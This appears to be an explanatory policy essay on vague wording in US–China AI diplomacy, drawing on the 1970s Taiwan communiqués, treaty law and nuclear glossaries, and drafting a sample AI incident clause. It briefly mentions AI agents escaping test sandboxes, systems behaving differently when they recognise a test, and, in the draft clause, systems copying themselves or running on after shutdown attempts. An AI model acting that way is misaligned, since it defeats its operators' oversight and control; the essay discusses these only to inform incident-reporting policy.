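On 11 November, a headline from Sputnik's Chinese service used the verb 启动 (qidong) for a new round of AI dialogue between the United States and China. The verb can mean "launch" or "have launched", so the headline could easily suggest that the talks had already begun. Chinese verbs have no tense, and nothing else in the headline showed whether the talks had happened. In the same article, Bessent said that his government had started working towards a new round on Trump's instructions. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the next exchange was still due and that the governments had announced no date.

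A week later, a photo caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as planned for November. The caption accompanied Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"). Neither government seems to have published an account of a session after that. Officials may have met without publicity, or the meeting may have been delayed until December.

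EconoTimes reports that Bessent wanted the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. Neither subject appears in China's summary of the September agreement. Abiri thinks the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Bessent's first subject.

"Consequential decisions" could include military ones, such as whether to board a ship, or a bank's decision to refuse a mortgage. The phrase is much less exact than the 2024 understanding, which applied human control to a single decision. An item on one side's agenda does not show that the other side has accepted it. If the Chinese side also put human control on its agenda, it might have meant a general's authority over a weapon, a company's ability to stop an agent, or Xi's broader demand in Shanghai for human control of AI as a whole.

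## Does vague wording help or hurt an agreement, and how can drafters make it precise?

Vague wording helps two governments reach an agreement if both know what they have left unsettled. It does harm when one of them thinks the words have a definite meaning, or when officials have to act on them quickly. The US–China communiqués of the 1970s contain an example of useful vagueness and one of a difference that one side hadn't noticed.

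### The arguments on each side

Diplomats call deliberate vagueness "constructive ambiguity", a phrase often linked to Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the first of those communiqués. Governments that disagree about a principle can still sign if each can read the text in its own way. Their officials then start to meet, and people who already know each other can argue about definitions more easily. The Brookings–CISS dialogue developed in roughly this way. Chris Meserole, who helped start it, told the Brookings webinar that the teams met for a few years before they published anything, and that private conversations and dinners helped them trust each other.

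Vague words also last longer. Negotiators who wrote an exact list of AI dangers in 2024 might have thought mainly of chatbots and missed the agents that broke out of their test environments two years later. The word "incident" covers those escapes without a new negotiation.

Vague wording may lead each side to think the other has promised more than it has. Suppose a Chinese official believes that "AI incidents" include any entry by an American AI agent into a Chinese network, while an American official believes the term covers only serious damage. They could work together for a year without noticing the difference. If an agent then got in and did little harm, and nobody told Beijing, the Chinese official might conclude that Washington had hidden the intrusion. That could damage trust more than having no agreement at all.

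Vague wording can also remove the reason to keep negotiating, because leaders have already announced a success. Its effect on an agreement therefore depends largely on whether the two sides refine their terms before the first crisis.

### "Acknowledge" and Taiwan

In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, the United States "acknowledged" that both China and Taiwan maintained there was only one China and said it did not challenge that position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*. At the time, Beijing and Taipei each claimed to be the government of all China, so the United States could acknowledge what they said without deciding who was right. The Chinese text uses 认识到 (renshi dao), "realise" or "be aware that", which is a fair match for "acknowledged".

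The communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979 uses "acknowledges" again, this time for "the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese verb, however, is now 承认 (chengren), which can mean "admit" but is also the normal verb for recognising a government. Earlier in the same communiqué, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing, and the Chinese text uses chengren there too, so Chinese readers don't see the difference in strength between the two English verbs.

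Clark's *China-US recognition* cites an American account in which the US side deliberately avoided "recognise" and insisted on "acknowledge". If that account is right, the negotiators chose the English wording with great care but paid almost no attention to the Chinese. Michel Oksenberg, a China specialist on the White House staff, found the translation problem two days after the communiqué took effect. In his memo, *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (1979), he recalled that the Americans had worked entirely from the English in the "hectic days" of mid-December and never saw the Chinese translation. The head of the US Liaison Office in Beijing had assured them that it posed no problems. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, later told the Senate that the United States regarded the English text as binding.

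The 1972 wording supports the case for vagueness. Both governments knew they disagreed about Taiwan, chose a verb that left the matter open in both languages, and began a relationship that has lasted more than fifty years. In 1979 the Americans didn't know the two texts differed, so they can't have intended the difference as a compromise.

The harm from the 1979 wording is harder to measure. A better translation would not have settled Taiwan's status, which the two governments dispute for much larger reasons. Still, Chinese officials can cite a text in which Washington seems to accept their position, while American officials can cite one in which it doesn't.

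However, nobody has had to act on either verb within the hour. Governments can leave a question of sovereignty open for decades, but officials running a channel for AI incidents must decide whether an event counts as an incident while it is still happening. The success of the 1972 wording is therefore weak evidence for using vague wording in such a channel.

### Why treaty law gives little help

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, has a rule for treaties written in more than one language. China has joined the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

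Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if the parties authenticate a treaty in two languages, meaning they formally adopt both texts as genuine, the texts have equal authority unless the parties agree that one should prevail. Interpreters presume that a term means the same in both. If they find a difference, they first use the usual methods of reading the words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and may look at the negotiating history. If the difference remains, they choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts, again considering the purpose.

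Suppose the 1979 communiqué were a treaty of this kind. An American lawyer would argue that chengren can mean "acknowledge", so the weaker meaning fits both texts. A Chinese lawyer would reply that chengren plainly means "recognise" earlier in the document, and that the drafters could have reused the weaker verb from 1972. Both lawyers could use the method in Article 33, but it isn't obvious which of them should win.

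The convention is even less useful for the AI statements. It applies to written agreements between states under international law, and governments often issue summit statements to avoid legal obligations. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing published separate accounts, so there was no pair of authenticated texts to reconcile. Readouts don't provide such a pair either.

Drafters of a political statement can include a line that gives the Chinese and English texts equal standing or specifies which one prevails in a disagreement. China has agreed to let the English text prevail in many investment treaties, but English isn't a neutral choice when the other party is the United States.

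### What the nuclear glossaries did

American and Chinese scientists had been discussing nuclear arms control for almost twenty years before they decided, in 2006, to define their terms in writing. They published the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* in 2008. Most of its roughly 1,000 terms are simple pairs, such as "heavy water" and 重水. The scientists wrote a common definition in both languages where a simple pair could mislead, and recorded the different meanings of terms that people used in several ways.

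"Nuclear weapon" has four definitions. The Russian one includes the means of delivering the weapon to its target, while NATO's covers only the device that explodes. A promise to halve the number of nuclear weapons might therefore cover missiles under the Russian definition but not under NATO's. For "limited deterrence", the scientists wrote that there was "no consensus on the definition". This kind of entry is probably the most useful to a negotiator, who learns from it not to rely on the term.

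The glossary also separates safety from security in Chinese. Weapon safety is 安全性 (anquanxing), the ability to avoid accidents, and weapon security is 保安性 (bao'anxing), the ability to prevent unauthorised use. But the book uses 核安全 (he anquan) both for "nuclear security" in its own Chinese title and for "nuclear safety" in the name of the Nuclear Safety Convention.

The Chinese for "incident", the word at the centre of the new AI channel, also varies. A "nuclear material incident" is 意外事件 (yiwai shijian), "unexpected event", with no definition. In another entry, "incidents" are 故障 (guzhang), "malfunctions". In the entry on weapon safety, "misuse" is 误操作 (wu caozuo), "operating error", whereas an AI specialist would assume that the English word meant intentional harm.

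The governments followed with their own glossary. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the "P5") agreed on 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian in the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (P5 Working Group, 2015). China led the work, which took four years. The Chinese text translates "safety, security" as 安全、安保 (anquan, anbao). The second edition (P5 Working Group, 2022) adds 60 terms and gives nuclear safety and nuclear security separate headings, 核安全 and 核安保. The P5 submitted it to the treaty's review conference through China's mission to the UN (P5, 2021).

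Chinese nuclear experts use anbao (安保) rather than anquan as their standard word for "security". If AI drafters borrowed it, 人工智能安保 would probably sound like AI for protecting buildings, because anbao suggests guards and bag checks in everyday Chinese. A glossary could give the phrase a technical meaning, but officials, companies and journalists would all have to learn it.

#### Did anyone use them?

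Little is known about how much the glossaries helped. The National Academies, which ran the American side of the 2008 project, report that they reviewed its impact and added a few terms. They also say it led to the five governments' glossary. Officials from those governments, interviewed for the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), said instead that their glossary came from the experience of US–Soviet treaty negotiations. Both accounts could be true. There seems to be no public record of a negotiation in which either glossary prevented a misunderstanding.

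The governments' glossary disappointed some countries without nuclear weapons, which complained that it borrowed definitions from existing glossaries and left out vocabulary about disarmament. One official replied that when five rivals accept an old definition, they reaffirm the work behind it. That is a fair point, but the European Leadership Network noted that such a group can be tempted to produce a long document of easy terms and avoid the difficult ones. An AI glossary could do the same by defining "neural network" at length and leaving out "incident".

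Both editions also carry a foreword that says the glossary has "no legal status" and does not change what any term means in an agreement or national law. This probably made it easier for the governments to sign. If drafters of an AI agreement want a glossary to have legal force, they have to say in the agreement that its definitions apply. They would also need to work faster, since four years is a long time in AI.

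### Definitions, lists, scenarios and translation checks

The most direct way to make a term precise is to define it in the agreement itself, for example with a sentence that starts "In this statement, 'loss of control' means". But the words in the definition can be vague too. The Brookings and CISS experts both relied on the idea of human oversight, and a reader can still ask how much oversight is enough. Negotiators who can't agree on a definition may end up with no clause at all.

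Drafters can avoid some of this vagueness by listing the specific events an agreement covers. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids and air traffic control, and help with the release of dangerous pathogens. An official can check whether a hospital's computers have stopped working without deciding whether this is a matter of safety or security. But any list leaves something out, and a government may treat whatever is missing as no concern of the other side. Drafters should therefore set a date for revising the list.

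A scenario annex would go further by describing a handful of imaginary events and recording whether each requires a warning. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the unofficial dialogue. She told the Brookings webinar that she made it impossible to tell which country had caused the accident, so that the participants could discuss a danger they shared. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese also played on the same team. Sometimes each side wrote the scenarios, and Schneider learned from the differences what each side feared most.

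Officials would find this harder than scholars do, because a government that signs an annex creates a precedent, while a scholar can easily change position. The government may also insist on keeping the scenarios secret, in which case outsiders still won't know what the agreement covers. A real event might not fit any single scenario either, since an agent might do half of what one describes and half of what another does.

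The easiest remedy is for both delegations to check both texts before anybody signs. A translator who has never seen the English text can test the Chinese version by translating it back into English. In December 1978 this might have revealed the strong verb in time, though the negotiators would still have had to decide what to do about it with the deadline two days away.

Careful review can also miss mismatches between the two languages. Experts in both countries reviewed the 2008 glossary, yet its entry on "fissionable material" gives uranium-236 as an example in English and uranium-238 in Chinese. Both examples are correct, so the mismatch does no harm there, but it could matter a great deal in a clause about which material a country must give up.

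### Technical exchange, selective sharing or standards?

At a Brookings discussion on 6 October 2026, less than two weeks after Xi's state visit, three American specialists offered different ways to begin AI dialogue (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026).

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges, which he thought could improve safety without binding either country to limits. His proposed topics included how to test for loss of control, how to examine systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that can contain a model. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same approach as "parallel" action, in which each side shares its methods but neither adopts a safety measure only because the other agrees to do so.

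This approach needs very little diplomatic vocabulary. Two engineers can compare how a model got out of a sandbox even if one calls it shikong and the other calls it a bug. But the same details might help a rival build better models or find weaknesses in existing ones, so each government may tell its engineers to say little.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, proposed "selective sharing" of information about worrying incidents. The two sides could start with cases that are already public and share more over time, without first negotiating exactly what each must disclose. Of the three proposals, Chan's is the closest to the case for vagueness, but it includes a way to reduce the vagueness later, because officials who had discussed twenty cases would have a good idea of what their counterparts consider an incident. However, governments would choose which cases to share and would be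 most tempted to leave out the embarrassing ones. Chan also thought an official dialogue with a "green light from the top" in China was important.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable model. "The short answer is no," he replied. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and suggested discussing standards, principles and guidelines instead.

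Of these, standards would do the most to make wording precise, because engineers usually define their terms before they set a requirement. Standards wouldn't remove the translation problem, though, as TC260's chatbot standard shows. Principles are easier to agree on, but they tend to consist of the words that cause trouble, such as "safe" and "controllable".

Officials could not yet use any of the three proposals to decide whether to send a warning. Technical exchange and selective sharing seem better first steps for an incident channel, since both would produce examples that drafters could then use to write a list.

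### An incident clause, rewritten

Imagine that negotiators start with this sentence, which neither government has proposed:

> Each side will notify the other of serious AI safety incidents, including loss of control.
>
> 双方将相互通报严重的人工智能安全事件，包括失控事件。

The translation is accurate, but the Chinese could include banned political content and the English probably wouldn't. Neither version specifies who loses control, or of what. A more precise sentence might be:

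> Each government will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed or run in its territory has (a) entered a computer network in the other's territory without the network owner's permission, (b) copied itself to a computer that the system's operator does not control, (c) kept running after its operator tried to shut it down, or (d) helped anyone to disrupt a hospital, power grid, water supply or air traffic control system in the other's territory.
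>
> 任何一方政府如获悉在其境内开发或运行的人工智能系统有下列行为之一，将在24小时内通知另一方政府：（一）未经网络所有者许可，进入另一方境内的计算机网络；（二）将自身复制到不受该系统运营者控制的计算机；（三）在其运营者试图将其关闭后仍继续运行；（四）帮助任何人扰乱另一方境内医院、电网、供水系统或空中交通管制系统的运行。

The new Chinese version contains neither anquan nor shikong, but small word choices still matter. It uses 将 (jiang), "will", because 应 (ying), "shall", would sound more like a legal duty. It translates "disrupt" as 扰乱 (raoluan) because the more common 破坏 (pohuai) can mean "destroy", and a hospital whose computers are down for a day has not been destroyed.

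Item (d) would require a government to give a warning only once it learned of the attack, so the government might prefer not to investigate. Item (a) would have required a warning about the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 only if the agent had entered a network in China. The clause also does not cover the chatbot that falsely claimed there were weapons parts on a Chinese cargo ship.

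The US government might object to the deadline, which looks like the kind of binding commitment it has resisted. American companies would worry that admitting to break-ins could lead to lawsuits. American negotiators would probably also want the agreement to cover AI help with biological or chemical weapons, given their concern about terrorists.

Beijing might object to the word "developed" because it could make China responsible for reporting what people abroad do with Chinese models they download. It might propose using only "run", which would leave out much of what worries the Americans. Some Chinese officials could also want the agreement to cover false political information, which Washington would almost certainly refuse.

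Read literally, item (a) would also require both governments to report intrusions by their own spies. Exempting government operations would solve that problem but leave out some of the incidents most likely to cause a crisis.

A compromise would be to require warnings for the listed events and add that either side "may raise" anything else it considers serious. Officials would know from the list when they must call, and the looser sentence would let them also discuss the cargo ship or a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

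### A checklist for readers

A reader who comes across anquan, shikong or their English equivalents in an AI document can ask:

1. Who issued it? A speech by Xi, a TC260 standard and a newspaper commentary carry very different weight.
2. Which words surround anquan? 数据安全 (data security) is fairly clear, and 政治安全 (political security) is explicit. 人工智能安全 (AI safety or security) needs more evidence.
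3. What risks does the text list? Malware, self-copying systems and subversion of state power are three different subjects, even under a single heading.
4. Who loses control, and of what? It could be an operator losing control of an agent, or a government losing control of weapons knowledge. If the text doesn't specify, don't assume that it means rogue AI.
5. What does the other language version say, and who wrote it? Two official texts can show what each government was willing to publish. A translation by a third party shows how one translator understood the original.
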